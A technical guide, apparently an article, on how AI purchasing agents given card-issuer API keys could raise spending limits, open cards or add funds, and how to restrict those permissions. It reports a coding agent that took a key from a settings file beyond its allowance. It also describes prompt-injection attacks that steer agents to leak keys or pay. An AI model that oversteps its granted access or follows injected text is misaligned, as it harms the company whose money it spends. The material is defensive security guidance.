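# Keeping card-issuing API credentials away from AI agents that spend money

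## Card limits, payment details and management keys

A virtual card is a payment card that exists only as a number, an expiry date and a security code, which work at online checkouts. The payments company Stripe and the financial technology company Mercury both offer virtual cards for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks, including purchases, without a person taking each step. The business running the agent sets a spending limit on the card, and purchases above the limit fail.

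Suppose a small company gives its purchasing agent a card with a limit of $200 a month. An engineer created the card and set the limit using a key to the card issuer's API (application programming interface, the commands one program can send to another over the internet). The engineer left the key in a settings file on the company server where the agent runs, and the agent can read that file. With the key, the agent could raise the limit to $2,000 or $20,000 in one request, then spend up to the new limit using the card number it already has.

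Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives an example of a request to change a card's spending limit. The request specifies the card, the new amount in cents and an interval such as a month, and it includes the account's secret key to prove that it comes from the company. Customers can change a limit "at any time", for instance to raise it after someone approves a bigger budget. Companies whose budgets change need this feature, but keeping the key where the agent can reach it creates a risk.

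### The parties to a card payment

The merchant is the shop that the agent buys from. The merchant's payment provider, the acquirer, passes the purchase to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which sets the technical rules and connects the acquirer to the card's issuer. Marqeta, which processes card payments for issuers, defines the issuer as the legal entity that holds the licence with the network and so carries the ultimate liability. An issuer processor such as Marqeta handles much of the daily work. It receives each purchase request, checks the card's status, security code and any country restrictions, and applies the customer's spending controls, such as an amount limit or a list of permitted merchant categories.

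That customer is the business that runs the card programme, here the small company. It decides how many cards exist, what each may spend and where the money comes from. Stripe's *How Issuing works* describes how the company's account is structured. The account has a funding source, the Issuing balance, which the company tops up from its bank. It also has cardholders, which are records of the people or businesses that cards belong to. One cardholder can have several cards, and the company can set a limit on the cardholder that all those cards share.

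This structure has no separate entry for the agent. The agent uses a cardholder's card, and the company can put the agent's name in the card's metadata to identify its purchases.

Partner banks issue the cards in both products for agents. Column N.A., for example, is the formal issuer of Mercury's debit cards. Developers tend to use "issuer" for whichever company's API they call, because they set the limit there.

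### One purchase, from checkout to settlement

On the fourth of the month, the agent has already spent $90 and orders a keyboard for $60. It enters the card details on the merchant's checkout page, and the request goes through the acquirer and the card network to the issuer's side for authorization, the decision to approve or decline.

According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks whether the balance is large enough, whether the card is active and whether the spending controls, including the $200 limit, allow the purchase. The total so far includes purchases that merchants have already charged and approvals still waiting, so the sum is $150 and the keyboard passes. If the keyboard had cost $120, Stripe would have declined it immediately and recorded the spending controls as the reason.

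A company can also approve or decline purchases itself. Under real-time authorization, Stripe sends the purchase details to the company's server and waits two seconds for an answer; Marqeta allows three. If the company hasn't set up such a server, purchases that pass the earlier checks are approved automatically. The answer then goes back through the network to the merchant, and Stripe holds $60 of the balance in reserve.

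No money has yet reached the merchant. The merchant must first capture the payment, which means claiming the approved amount. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, this normally happens within 24 hours, though hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. The network then sends out the day's claims in batches, which is called clearing. In settlement, it collects the money from issuers and pays it to acquirers. According to Marqeta's *Card program clearing and settlement*, clearing usually happens on the same day and settlement takes one to three days.

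The spending controls and the card's status do not apply at capture, and a capture of an approved purchase always succeeds. If the company freezes the card an hour after a bad purchase, it still pays for that purchase, although the freeze blocks later ones.

The limit therefore applies to approvals, and the final bill can be somewhat higher. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* warns that merchants may add tips and fees later, which can push the total over the limit. It also says the running total is kept on a best-effort basis and can lag by up to 30 seconds, which suggests that several purchases in quick succession could each be approved against an out-of-date total. Changing the limit itself is a more serious problem than these overruns, and it requires a different credential.

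### Two kinds of credential

A payment credential is what the agent needs to pay, either the card's number, expiry date and security code or a token that stands in for them. Stripe can give agents an ordinary virtual card, a single-use card or one of several kinds of token. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a stricter arrangement in Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. The agent requests permission to spend and receives a one-time card or token only after a person approves the request. Link can tie that card or token to an amount, a currency and a merchant.

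A management key is an API key or login session that can create cards, change their limits or move money to fund them.

| | Payment credential | Management key |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Card number, expiry date and security code, or a token | API key or login session |
| Place of use | The merchant's checkout | The issuer's API or website |
| Power | Buying things | Creating cards, changing limits, adding funds |
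| What restrains it | Spending controls, card status, balance | The permissions of the key or login |
| Likely loss after a theft | What remains of the limit | Whatever the thief can raise the limits to, while funds last |

Payment details and management keys differ clearly in principle, but a developer can give an agent both without noticing. Stripe's *Issuing for your business* shows how to create a cardholder, issue a card and retrieve its number and security code, and it uses the same secret key in the requests that issue the card and read its details. A developer who copies the example unchanged so that an agent can look up its own card number also gives the agent the power to issue cards.

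### API keys, restricted keys and MCP servers

An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. It works like a password, except that the program usually reads it from a file or setting instead of someone typing it. Stripe gives each new account a secret key. According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any "person, agent, or system" that has this key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds and triggering payouts.

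The alternative is a restricted key. The customer chooses "none", "read" or "write" access for each type of record in the account. Anyone who obtains a key that can only read disputes can do nothing else with it. Stripe recommends restricted keys over secret keys in general, and especially for AI agents.

Despite its name, a restricted Stripe key with write permission for cards can presumably still raise a card's limit, because Stripe classes every request that creates or updates a record as a write. That would make it a management key like any other. Stripe's *API keys* also describes an agent-tagged key, which the customer marks as belonging to an AI agent and which makes certain sensitive actions wait for a reviewer. Issuers differ considerably in how finely they let customers divide these powers.

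An agent can also use an API without seeing the key. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. An MCP server offers an agent a set of tools, which the MCP documentation defines as functions that let a model perform actions or retrieve information. The application running the agent connects to the server, which may run on the same computer or remotely. The agent picks a tool and fills in the details, and the server carries out the call.

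Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server with three tools. One searches the API for a suitable command, another reads data, and the third, `stripe_api_write`, creates, changes and deletes data. The user connects either with a key tagged for agents or through OAuth, which lets a person grant a program access without giving it a key. From December 2026, the server rejects full-access secret keys and any restricted keys that lack the agent tag.

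Stripe lists methods for its MCP server that let an agent read cards and cardholders, and accounts with additional access can have an agent create them too. Searching the server for stray keys is therefore not enough for the company with the $200 card, because a connection with the right permissions is effectively a management key, even if the agent never sees a key.

### How an agent comes to use a management key

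Often the operator has given the agent the management key. An agent that watches for suspicious purchases is more useful if it can freeze the card, and Stripe's guide to cards for agents suggests giving it that ability. In the guide's examples, the requests to freeze a card and to raise its limit go to the same address with the same secret key, and differ only in the field they change. The guide also suggests that agents track spending against a budget and, when it nears the limit, notify the cardholder "or adjust the limit". An operator who follows this advice literally lets the agent set its own spending limit. Even an agent that is working normally may raise the limit because that seems the obvious fix for a declined purchase.

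An agent may also find a key that nobody meant it to have. This is a particular risk with coding agents, because they read files as part of their work and keys are often stored in files. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that a coding agent used up its subscription allowance, took an API key from a settings file in its working directory and ran up about $453 of metered charges in a day. That key paid for AI usage, not card purchases, but an agent that meets an obstacle while spending could likewise use a card-issuing key within its reach to get past it.

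An agent can also be manipulated through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model acts on them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, with the AI as the target. The attacker needs no access to the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve the candidate. A purchasing agent reads product pages, invoices and supplier emails, any of which could contain an instruction to raise the card's limit to complete the order.

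David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this weakness may never go away. A language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two apart. He recommends that designers treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has. OpenAI is more hopeful about training models to recognise such attacks, but it too advises users to limit an agent's access to what the task requires.

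Attackers have started trying this against live agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found web pages with hidden instructions for extracting data such as API keys, and that the security company Forcepoint found one with complete instructions for an agent to carry out a PayPal transaction. These findings do not show that any agent obeyed the instructions.

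A clear instruction never to touch card limits may well restrain an agent that would otherwise raise one to be helpful. It protects much less against hostile text, which is written to override instructions. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach works in both cases.

### Why an issuer's limit depends on who can edit it

The issuer's card limit solves only part of the problem. An agent that has only the card number cannot get past a $200 limit by changing the company's software, because the issuer checks each purchase on its own machines. This makes the limit far better than an instruction asking the agent to spend no more than $200.

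The issuer checks each purchase against whatever limit is on file at that moment. It has no separate record of what the company's managers agreed, and it treats any request with a valid key and sufficient permissions as the company's own decision. If such a request raises a card's limit from $200 to $20,000, the issuer will enforce the new limit.

An agent, or an outsider steering it, could also raise the limit, make a purchase and restore the limit within a minute. Stripe would record an ordinary approval, and the merchant would still be paid, because the limit doesn't apply at capture. Someone who checked the account later would see a $200 limit and a purchase that exceeded it, and would have to search the API request log to find out why.

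Even then, the balance can run out, and Stripe by default blocks any single purchase above $10,000 unless the customer contacts support to remove that limit. Neither restraint is close to $200. The agent also doesn't need to change the original card if its key can create another. A new Stripe card has a default limit of $500 a day if none is specified.

Mercury's *Agent cards* describes a product designed to prevent an agent from raising the limits on its own cards, or from creating many cards and spending on all of them at once. An agent with access to Mercury's API can read the number, expiry date and security code of an agent card, but only a person using the web or mobile app can create such a card, change its limit or unfreeze it. The agent can still create ordinary virtual cards through the API, but it cannot read their numbers.

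This prevents anyone from editing the limit through the API, so only people who can log in to the app can change it. Their login sessions then serve as the management keys. If the company lets the agent operate a browser in which an administrator is signed in to Mercury, the agent may be able to change the limit through the same page the administrator would use.

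## Which API calls raise the amount an agent can spend

How much the agent can spend depends on the $200 limit on its card, how many cards exist, whether they share a limit and how much money is behind them. An issuer's API has requests that can change each of these. The agent's effective cap is the most it could spend in a period, counting every card, limit and funding source it can create or change. To work out this cap, a company should start by listing the requests that can raise it.

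Spending limits that the spender can edit have already failed outside card payments. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that a developer used up a company's budget for Cursor, an AI coding tool, and then found a flaw that let them raise it by more than $1 million. The security firm OX Security advised companies that use such platforms to review their billing settings and turn on admin-only controls.

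For a business with Stripe cards, the list looks like this:

| Effect | Request |
|---|---|
| Raise or remove a card's limit, or shorten its interval | Update a card (`spending_controls`) |
| Allow more merchant categories or countries | Update a card or cardholder (`spending_controls`) |
| Unfreeze a card | Update a card (`status`) |
| Move a card to another financial account | Update a card (`financial_account`) |
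| Open another card | Create a card |
| Raise the limit that a cardholder's cards share | Update a cardholder (`spending_controls`) |
| Add a cardholder | Create a cardholder |
| Put more money behind the cards | Create a top-up, transfer between balances, add a bank account |
| Pay without a card | Send money from a Treasury account |

Four of these rows use the same request. Stripe's *Update a card* describes a single call that can freeze a card, raise its limit, or change its merchant categories or financial account. A company that wants an agent to be able to freeze its card but not make the other changes therefore can't rely on allowing this request and blocking others. It also needs a check on the fields inside the request.

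### Changing or removing a limit

An agent can raise its spending limit by entering a larger amount or by shortening the interval, which can have just as large an effect. If the agent changes its limit from $200 a month to $200 a day, it can spend $6,200 in a 31-day month, although the amount on file is still $200. A limit of $200 per purchase does not cap monthly spending. Privacy.com, which sells virtual cards, states in *Update card* that a card with a per-transaction limit approves multiple purchases if each one is under the limit.

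An API call can also remove a limit entirely. Stripe's guide to cards for agents says customers can remove limits for "trusted agents with broad mandates". The payments company Checkout.com stores each limit as a separate record, and its *Controls* reference includes a request that deletes one. At Lithic, another card-issuing company, a card limit of zero means that no limit applies, according to Lithic's *Spend Limits*. On the account that the cards belong to, however, Lithic enforces a daily or monthly limit of zero as a limit of $0. An alert that only checks for larger amounts would miss both a deleted limit and a change from $200 to $0 on a Lithic card, which looks like a reduction but removes the limit.

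A limit's list of merchant categories is easier to overlook. Each Stripe limit counts only purchases in its listed categories, or all purchases if it has no list. If the agent's $200 limit has no list and someone updates it to cover only fast food restaurants, the amount and interval stay the same, but the agent's other purchases no longer count towards any limit on the card.

### Merchant categories and frozen cards

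Merchant categories normally control where an agent can spend, but they also affect how much it can spend when a company has set limits for particular categories. For example, if a card works only at office supply shops and has a $200 monthly limit on office supplies, an agent that adds airlines to the permitted categories can buy flights with no monthly limit. Stripe warns that spending limits alone don't block categories, and recommends pairing them with a list of allowed or blocked categories. A limit on all purchases is safer still, because it applies even if someone permits more categories.

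Country restrictions work in a similar way, and some issuers can also restrict a card to named merchants. Checkout.com has a control for this, and Stripe is testing one in a private preview. A management key may be able to change any of these settings.

A freeze is just as easy to reverse. In Stripe's API, a frozen card has the status `inactive`, and the same request that froze it can set it back to `active`. Only the `canceled` status is permanent. At Wise, an international payments company, a freeze is also reversible and a block is permanent, and its *Card controls* advises blocking a card if its details have leaked.

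After an incident, the company has to revoke the agent's management key as well as freeze or cancel its card. If the card is only frozen, an agent that still has the key may unfreeze it. Cancelling the card is better, but if the key can create cards, the agent can replace the cancelled one within seconds.

### New cards and new cardholders

Stripe's *Create a card* requires only a cardholder, a currency and a choice between physical and virtual. Spending controls are optional. The new card is inactive unless the request also sets the `status` field to `active`.

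Single-use cards don't solve this problem if the agent can create cards, because it can open a new one for every purchase. According to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a customer can have Stripe cancel a virtual card automatically after a chosen number of payments. The customer sets that number when creating the card, and the request to update a card has no field for it, so an agent apparently can't make its single-use card reusable.

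Creating a new cardholder takes more effort. The example record in Stripe's *Update a cardholder* lacks several required items, including a first and last name and the date the person accepted the terms. Stripe may block purchases until it finishes reviewing the cardholder's identity. This may delay an agent that invents a cardholder, but a program could probably fill in the missing items. An agent can also avoid the review of a new cardholder by using the same update request to raise an existing cardholder's limit.

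Which of these requests matters most depends on the issuer. Stripe lets customers set limits on individual cards, so each new card can come with its own allowance. According to Marqeta's *Controlling spending*, its limits apply to users (cardholders) or card products (groups of cards with the same properties), not to individual cards. If a user has a limit of $100 a day, all of that user's cards share it, so another card adds nothing. If a card product has a limit of $100 a day, giving one of its cards to a new user raises the total, because each user gets a separate $100 even if they share a parent account.

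The customer's key can't change some limits. In live use, only Marqeta can create or change controls that apply to a whole card programme. At Wise, all the cards on a business profile share a limit that the customer can edit but can't remove or raise above Wise's maximum. Wise's *Create or update cardholder limits* describes a request that sets daily and monthly limits across one cardholder's cards.

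### The money behind the cards

*Cards*, from Increase, a company that offers banking services through an API, states that a card can never spend more than the account's available balance, however high its limit. Many companies use a small balance as their last safeguard, but this works only if the agent can't add money to the account.

At Stripe, an agent can refill the Issuing balance without knowing a bank account number. According to Stripe's *Create a top-up*, a top-up request requires only an amount and a currency, and by default the money comes from the bank account that the company set up in its dashboard. To send the money to the Issuing balance, the agent also has to name that balance as the destination, as the example in Stripe's *Issuing balance* does. Since June 2026, a top-up can also specify a different US bank account, according to Stripe's *Adds payment method and payment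 method options to the Top-ups API* (2026).

Top-ups can take up to five business days, which gives the company some time to notice them. Transfers from the company's main Stripe balance, where its customers' payments arrive, are instant in the US and work at any hour. If a shop takes $40,000 a week through Stripe, an agent may therefore be able to spend far more than the shop's Issuing balance. Stripe offers the API for these transfers only to customers in a private beta, but people can make the same transfers in the dashboard, so an agent with a logged-in browser might be able to as well.

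Connecting a new bank account is harder. Stripe's *Funding Issuing balances with Connect* describes the process for platforms that fund their customers' accounts. The platform submits the bank details, Stripe sends two small deposits within a day or two, and the platform confirms the amounts. An agent with a key could submit the details but would need to see the bank statement to confirm the amounts, which bookkeeping agents often can.

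In the UK and the EU, Stripe doesn't offer top-ups that pull money from a bank account. A company there has to send the money from its own bank, and a Stripe key can't start that payment. If the key has permission to make transfers from the main Stripe balance, it could still move earnings from there, although this takes a business day.

An agent may be able to spend more without adding money if it can change the card's `financial_account` field, which assigns the card to a different account. If a company keeps $1,000 in one account for its agent and $50,000 in another for suppliers, changing this field could let the agent's card draw on the $50,000.

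### Paying without a card

Card limits apply only to card purchases. If the same key can send a bank transfer, the agent can spend money without using the card or changing its limit. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* lists MCP tools that set up a recipient, send money to them and transfer money between Stripe balances. Each tool needs a different write permission, and none needs permission to change a card.

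By default, a person has to approve any live movement of money through these tools. Stripe requires this approval for sending and transferring money but not for setting up a recipient, so an agent could, without approval, prepare everything except the payment. The documentation describes this check for agents that use the MCP server, so the check may not apply when an agent uses a key directly.

The other route may be through a different supplier. The coding agent that ran up $453 in metered charges also had a key for Google's Gemini models in the same settings file, according to the user's report, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. A company listing the ways its agent can pay should therefore include every key the agent can read, not only those from the card issuer.

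### How Stripe combines limits

When a card falls under several limits, Stripe applies the strictest. If a cardholder has a limit of $100 per purchase and the card has a limit of $50 per purchase, Stripe declines any purchase above $50. Increase also applies the strictest of the limits on a card.

A spending limit shared by all of a cardholder's cards is the natural safeguard against an agent that opens more cards, because ten cards under a $3,000 cardholder limit can still spend only $3,000 in total.

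Spending on a card also counts toward the limit on its replacement. If the agent spends $150 on a card and the company replaces it with one that has a $200 monthly limit, the agent can spend only $50 more that month. According to Stripe's *Replacement cards*, approvals on the old card also move to the new one. But this happens only if the request names the old card in the optional `replacement_for` field. If the agent leaves the field out, Stripe creates an unrelated card whose spending count starts at zero.

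If a new card has no spending limit set, Stripe applies a default of $500 a day. That allows $15,500 over 31 days, which is a lot for a company that thinks in terms of $200 a month. Stripe mentions this default only for new cards, so removing the limit from an existing card may not restore it. Customers can ask Stripe's support team to disable both the default and the $10,000 cap on each purchase.

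Other limits depend on the product. Stripe restricts customers on its standard card programme to 25 new cards a week, $500 per card per day and $5,000 a week in total, and raises these limits only on request. Its custom programme has no such limits. Stripe's *Treasury* lists default US limits of $30,000 per purchase and $30,000 a day for cards on its Treasury accounts. Lithic's default account limits are $1,250 a day and $5,000 a month.

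Issuers also define the periods for spending limits differently. Stripe's daily and monthly limits start at midnight UTC, so an agent could spend a full month's allowance just before midnight on the last day of the month and another just after. Lithic uses rolling windows, and its monthly window covers only about the last 25 days, so an agent that spends its whole allowance on the 1st could spend the same amount again before the month ends.

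### Calculating the effective cap

These rules fit into one formula:

**effective cap = min(available funds, sum over cardholders of min(cardholder limit, sum of that cardholder's card limits))**

Here "min" means the smallest of the values in the brackets. For each cardholder, the calculation takes the smaller of the cardholder's own limit and the sum of the limits on that person's cards. It then adds the results for all cardholders. The agent can spend no more than the smaller of that total and the money available.

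All the limits have to cover the same period, so a limit of $500 a day becomes $15,500 for a 31-day month. A missing card or cardholder limit counts as infinite. So does a limit that covers only one purchase or only some of the permitted merchant categories, because it doesn't cap total spending for the month. Available funds include the current balance, any automatic top-ups due in the period and any credit line. If the issuer sets its own limit on the whole account, that limit goes in the outer brackets next to available funds. Delayed counting and late charges can push the actual bill slightly higher than the calculated maximum.

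With the current settings, the formula gives the most an agent could spend using only its payment credentials. An agent with a management key can change those settings, so the company should work out the highest result the agent could reach. Increasing any number in the formula can only raise the result or leave it unchanged, so the worst case comes from setting every number the key can change to the highest value the issuer accepts. If the issuer accepts any amount for a number, that number no longer limits spending and can be dropped from the formula. The card limits can also be dropped if the key can create cards, because the agent can keep adding to their sum.

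### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has one cardholder in its Stripe account, for its purchasing agent. The agent has one card with a limit of $200 a month. The cardholder has a limit of $3,000 a month, because the company expects to give the agent more cards later. The Issuing balance is $5,000, with no automatic top-ups or credit line.

| What the agent has | Calculation | Effective cap per month |
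|---|---|---|
| Payment credential only | min($5,000, min($3,000, $200)) | $200 |
| Also permission to write cards | min($5,000, $3,000) | $3,000 |
| Also permission to write cardholders | $5,000 balance only | $5,000 |
| Also permission to add funds | Nothing left in the formula | Whatever the bank account or credit line allows |

With permission to write cards, the agent can raise its card limit to $3,000. It can also leave the original card alone and open fourteen more with limits of $200 each, for the same total. An alert on the original card's limit would catch only the first method.

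An agent with write permission for cardholders can get around the $3,000 limit by raising it or creating another cardholder, which leaves only the $5,000 balance to limit its spending. If the agent can also add funds, it can spend beyond that balance. Stripe's standard programme would still hold spending to roughly $22,000 a month through its ceiling of $5,000 a week. On the custom programme, the only limit on the total would be the bank account or credit line.

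If this agent could write cardholders and add funds but not write cards, its effective cap would still be $200, because its only card would still have that limit. For this company, removing permission to write cards does more to limit spending than removing the other two permissions together, provided the key can't send money by another route. At a company that gave its card a high limit and relied on the cardholder limit to restrict spending, permission to write cardholders would be enough to raise the cap.

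Now suppose the company never set a cardholder limit. The agent's cap without a management key is still $200, so nothing looks different in normal use. But permission to write cards now raises the cap from $200 to $5,000, instead of stopping at $3,000. The agent wouldn't need to choose a limit, because ten new cards with Stripe's default of $500 a day could empty the balance in one day while staying within the standard programme's limits on cards and weekly spending.

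A cardholder limit also protects less if the agent can create cards for other cardholders. Suppose the company adds two employees, each with a cardholder limit of $1,500 a month. The agent could open new cards under their names and, if its key can also read card numbers, spend on those too. The three cardholder limits, including the agent's own, add up to $6,000, so the $5,000 balance becomes the effective cap even though the agent can't change any of the limits. If one employee has no limit, the balance is the only cap, however low the company sets the agent's own limit. The calculation therefore has to include every cardholder for whom the key can create a card.

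## What each issuer's API keys can be allowed to do

In the worked example, an agent without write access to cards could spend only $200 a month, provided its key couldn't send money another way. Whether a company can withhold that access depends on how the issuer divides up permissions. One issuer in this comparison offers a single key that does everything. The others offer separate permissions, but one permission often covers both a harmless action, such as freezing a card, and a dangerous one, such as raising its limit.

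A company can check this by writing down which permission allows each request that raises a spending cap, then doing the same for the requests its agent needs. Any permission that appears on both lists needs a closer look.

### Stripe's restricted keys

A Stripe secret key allows every request on the list, while a restricted key starts with no permissions. Stripe's *API permissions reference* shows which permission a restricted key needs for each request:

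| Effect | Permission |
|---|---|
| Open a card, change its limit or categories, freeze or unfreeze it, move it to another financial account | `issuing_card_write` |
| Add a cardholder, raise the limit a cardholder's cards share | `issuing_cardholder_write` |
| Top up from a bank account | `top_up_write` |
| Transfer money between Stripe balances | `balance_transfer_write` |
| Change an Issuing credit policy | `issuing_credit_policy_write` |
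| Save a US bank account and confirm its test deposits | `v2_account_merchant_write` |
| Send money without a card | `outbound_payment_write`, `outbound_transfer_write`, `treasury_outbound_payment_write`, `treasury_outbound_transfer_write`, `payout_write` |

Because `issuing_card_write` covers both creating and updating a card, a key that can freeze a card can also raise its limit or create new cards. The reference lists no permission for freezing alone.

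More usefully, cardholder limits have their own permission. In the worked example, a program with `issuing_card_write` but not `issuing_cardholder_write` could raise spending to at most $3,000 a month. If a company has several cardholders, each needs a limit.

An agent that only buys things needs none of the funding permissions. Stripe has several permissions for sending money, partly because it has an older and a newer API for moving money, so it is easy to miss one. Someone who withholds `treasury_outbound_payment_write` may still leave `outbound_payment_write` switched on. This is most likely when the customer starts with broad permissions and removes the unnecessary ones later, which is one of the methods Stripe suggests. For an agent's key, it is safer to start with every permission set to "none" and add only what it needs.

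Another permission to withhold is `webhook_write`. Webhooks are messages that Stripe sends to the company's server about events such as a purchase or a change to a card. A key with this permission can delete the address that receives them, which could stop an alert about a raised limit from arriving. Real-time authorization also relies on these messages.

The reference has no row for retrieving a single card, so it doesn't show which permission a key needs to see a card's number. It also lists only the recommended permission for each request but says that every request falls under "at least one", so other permissions may allow the same request. A broader permission called `issuing_write` appears once, for updating a balance transfer, but its name suggests that it may cover more. Before relying on a restricted key, a company should therefore confirm in a sandbox, Stripe's test environment,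 that the key's forbidden requests fail.

Stripe also recommends using a sandbox to work out which permissions a program needs. The customer runs the program, checks the key's log for failed requests and adds the missing permissions, which are listed in the error messages. This method can give a spending agent too much access. The first time the agent tries to freeze a card, the request fails, and a developer who adds the permission shown in the error also lets the agent raise its own limit.

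Many monitoring tasks need no write permission. An agent that tracks its own spending needs only `issuing_authorization_read` and `issuing_transaction_read`, yet Stripe's guide to cards for agents uses a secret key even for listing past purchases. The guide's example of adjusting a limit sets a monthly limit of $400, just after showing a card with a limit of $500. Any Stripe permission that allows this apparent reduction also allows a request to set the limit to $5,000.

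### Stripe's MCP server

The ban Stripe has set for December 2026 on secret keys and untagged restricted keys removes the worst way to connect an agent to Stripe's MCP server. But an agent that can read a secret key in a settings file can still skip the server and call the API directly.

The agent tag doesn't narrow a key's permissions either. A tagged key with `issuing_card_write` can still change limits, subject to any approval rules that apply to the key.

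Stripe's documentation for the server covers reading cards and, for some accounts, creating them, but doesn't mention updating them. An agent connected this way may therefore be unable to raise the limit on its existing card, but if it has access to the create methods, it could open another card with a higher limit.

Many MCP clients, the applications that connect agents to MCP servers, ask the user to approve each tool before the agent runs it. On Stripe's server, a user who permanently approves `stripe_api_write` to let the agent edit customer records also approves it for opening cards, if the connection permits that. The connection's permissions therefore matter more than the list of approved tools.

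One advantage of an OAuth connection over a key is that it expires 14 days after the user authorises it, so a forgotten test connection stops working by itself. Administrators can also switch off MCP access for the whole team, separately for live accounts and sandboxes.

### Privacy.com

Privacy.com doesn't document any way to limit what an API key can do. Its help page *What is the Privacy API* warns that the key "grants full access to your account" and that the customer is responsible for all financial activity associated with it.

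The company's guide for agent developers, *How to Integrate the Privacy API Into Your Agentic Workflow* (2026), uses this one key for everything, both managing cards and obtaining their payment credentials. A request to create a card returns its number, security code and expiry date. A second type of request pauses, reopens or permanently closes the card, or changes its limit, depending on the request's fields.

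The guide includes Python code with functions for creating, pausing and closing cards and for listing transactions. It has no function for reopening a card or raising a limit, but an agent that can read the file can write those functions itself, because the key is at the top. The function that creates cards also accepts any limit.

Privacy.com also has an MCP server, and *MCP Server* describes two ways to connect. Most clients send the user to a browser to sign in and authorise access, while some, such as the coding tool Cursor, need the full API key. The server's tools include:

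- `create_card`, which opens a card, with an optional spending limit
- `get_pan`, which returns a card's full number, security code and expiry date
- `unpause_card`, which reactivates a paused card
- `update_card_spend_limit`, which changes the amount and, optionally, the period

*Privacy.com*, Anthropic's directory page for connecting the service to Claude models, lists all four among the connector's ten tools. An agent with this connector can open a card and read its number in two calls. If a hostile web page takes control of the agent, the attacker can do both, and pausing the agent's card does little to stop the attacker because the agent can reopen it. Anthropic warns on the same page that it doesn't control which tools developers offer.

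Separate tools for separate actions help if the user's client can block individual tools. The user can then leave `list_transactions` and `pause_card` on and turn off the tools that create cards, reopen them, change their limits or reveal their numbers. Stripe's single write tool doesn't allow this. But the block is only a client setting, and the credential behind the connection may still have full access. An agent that can edit the client's settings, or that finds the API key, can get around the block.

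A company can still keep the key away from its agent. In the guide's sample workflow, an "orchestration layer" creates the card, and the agent only reads the details and pays. If that layer is a separate program and gives the agent only the card details, the agent never needs the key.

### Brex, Airwallex, Checkout.com and Meow

Brex, which provides company cards and expense software, limits what an API access token can do through named permissions called scopes. The `cards.readonly` scope allows viewing cards, `cards` also allows managing them, and `cards.pan` allows reading card numbers. Budgets and transfers have their own scopes. Based on this list, permission to read card numbers appears properly separate from permission to manage cards.

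However, Brex's example contradicts the list. Brex labels a request for a card's number and security code as needing `cards.readonly` or `cards`, and doesn't mention `cards.pan`. If the example is right, a token created for reporting can reveal the number and security code of every card it can access. A company can check by making the request with a token that has only `cards.readonly`.

Brex's `cards` scope appears to cover both freezing cards and raising their limits, as Stripe's permission does. Some Brex cards have no spending controls of their own, so their limit presumably comes from a budget or another setting. Withholding the `budgets` scope may protect those limits, but a token with the `cards` scope could still be used to create a new card that has its own limit.

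Brex is stricter about who can create credentials. Only account and card administrators can create tokens in its dashboard, and Brex emails all of them whenever someone creates or revokes one. These emails would alert them if an agent used a logged-in browser to make itself a new token.

At Airwallex, an international payments company, an API key with read access to cards can retrieve the card numbers. Airwallex's *API key scopes* lists "Get sensitive card details" under the Read scope for cards, along with requests that list cards and show their remaining limits. A company might give a monitoring agent this scope because it sounds safe, and the agent could then pay with any card in the account. The Write scope covers creating, activating and updating cards, so it too apparently allows both opening cards and changing their limits. Cardholders, linked bank accounts and direct debit deposits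 each have their own scope.

Meow, a business banking company, takes almost the opposite approach. Meow's *Get Card PAN* lets a program claim a card's number only once and requires the `cards:write` scope. The one-claim limit protects well against a later leak. But an agent that fetches its own card number needs a key that can manage cards, so another program should make the claim and pass the card details to the agent.

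Checkout.com comes closest to separating permission to change limits from permission to manage cards. It has one pair of read and write scopes for managing cards and another for spending controls. The scopes are separate because of its design, which *Controls* describes as storing each limit as a separate record attached to a card. A program with the write scope for cards but not for controls should be able to suspend a card but not change its limit.

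This division of scopes helps less when a program needs to create cards. Checkout.com requires a separate request to add a spending limit to a new card, so a program that can create cards but not controls might produce cards with no limit. Control profiles, which apply shared rules to groups of cards, don't solve this because they can restrict merchants and categories but can't set a spending limit. The scope for writing controls covers creating, changing and deleting them, so a program that can lower a limit can also remove it. These scopes apply to Checkout.com's OAuth credentials, which programs exchange for temporary access tokens.

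| Company | Credential | Can a key read card numbers but not manage cards? | Can it freeze cards but not raise limits? | Can it open cards but not change limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Secret or restricted key; OAuth for MCP | Unclear | No | No |
| Privacy.com | One key with full access; OAuth for MCP | No | No | No |
| Brex | Token with scopes | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
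| Airwallex | Full or scoped key | Yes | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Checkout.com | Secret key, or OAuth with scopes | Probably | Probably | Yes, but the new card may have no limit |

A "yes" in the card numbers column is useful for an agent that has to look up its own card details, but a drawback for one that only writes spending reports, because the same permission may let it pay.

### What the permissions leave out

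None of these issuers lists a permission to lower a limit but not raise it, or to freeze a card but not unfreeze it. A company would also benefit from a key tied to a single card, or one that can raise limits only up to a fixed amount, such as $300. The listed permissions apply to whole types of record, so a key that can update the purchasing agent's card can normally update the finance director's card as well.

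This is probably because API permissions usually depend on the type of request, and raising a limit is the same type of request as lowering it, with a different number. To tell them apart, the issuer would have to compare the new limit with the current one, then do the same for the period, the merchant categories and every other field that affects spending. Issuers could build this, but Mercury's agent cards avoid the problem by not allowing limit changes through the API.

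Until issuers offer such permissions, a company can add the comparison itself with a broker, a small service that holds the management key, never gives it to the agent, and lets the agent request only a few fixed operations. For example, when the agent asks to lower its limit, the broker checks the request and sends its own request to the issuer.

Brex has separate endpoints for locking, unlocking, updating and terminating a card, so a broker that only locks cards can forward requests to the locking endpoint and block the rest. Stripe and Privacy.com each use one endpoint for all of these changes, so the broker has to control the contents of each request.

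### A minimal broker

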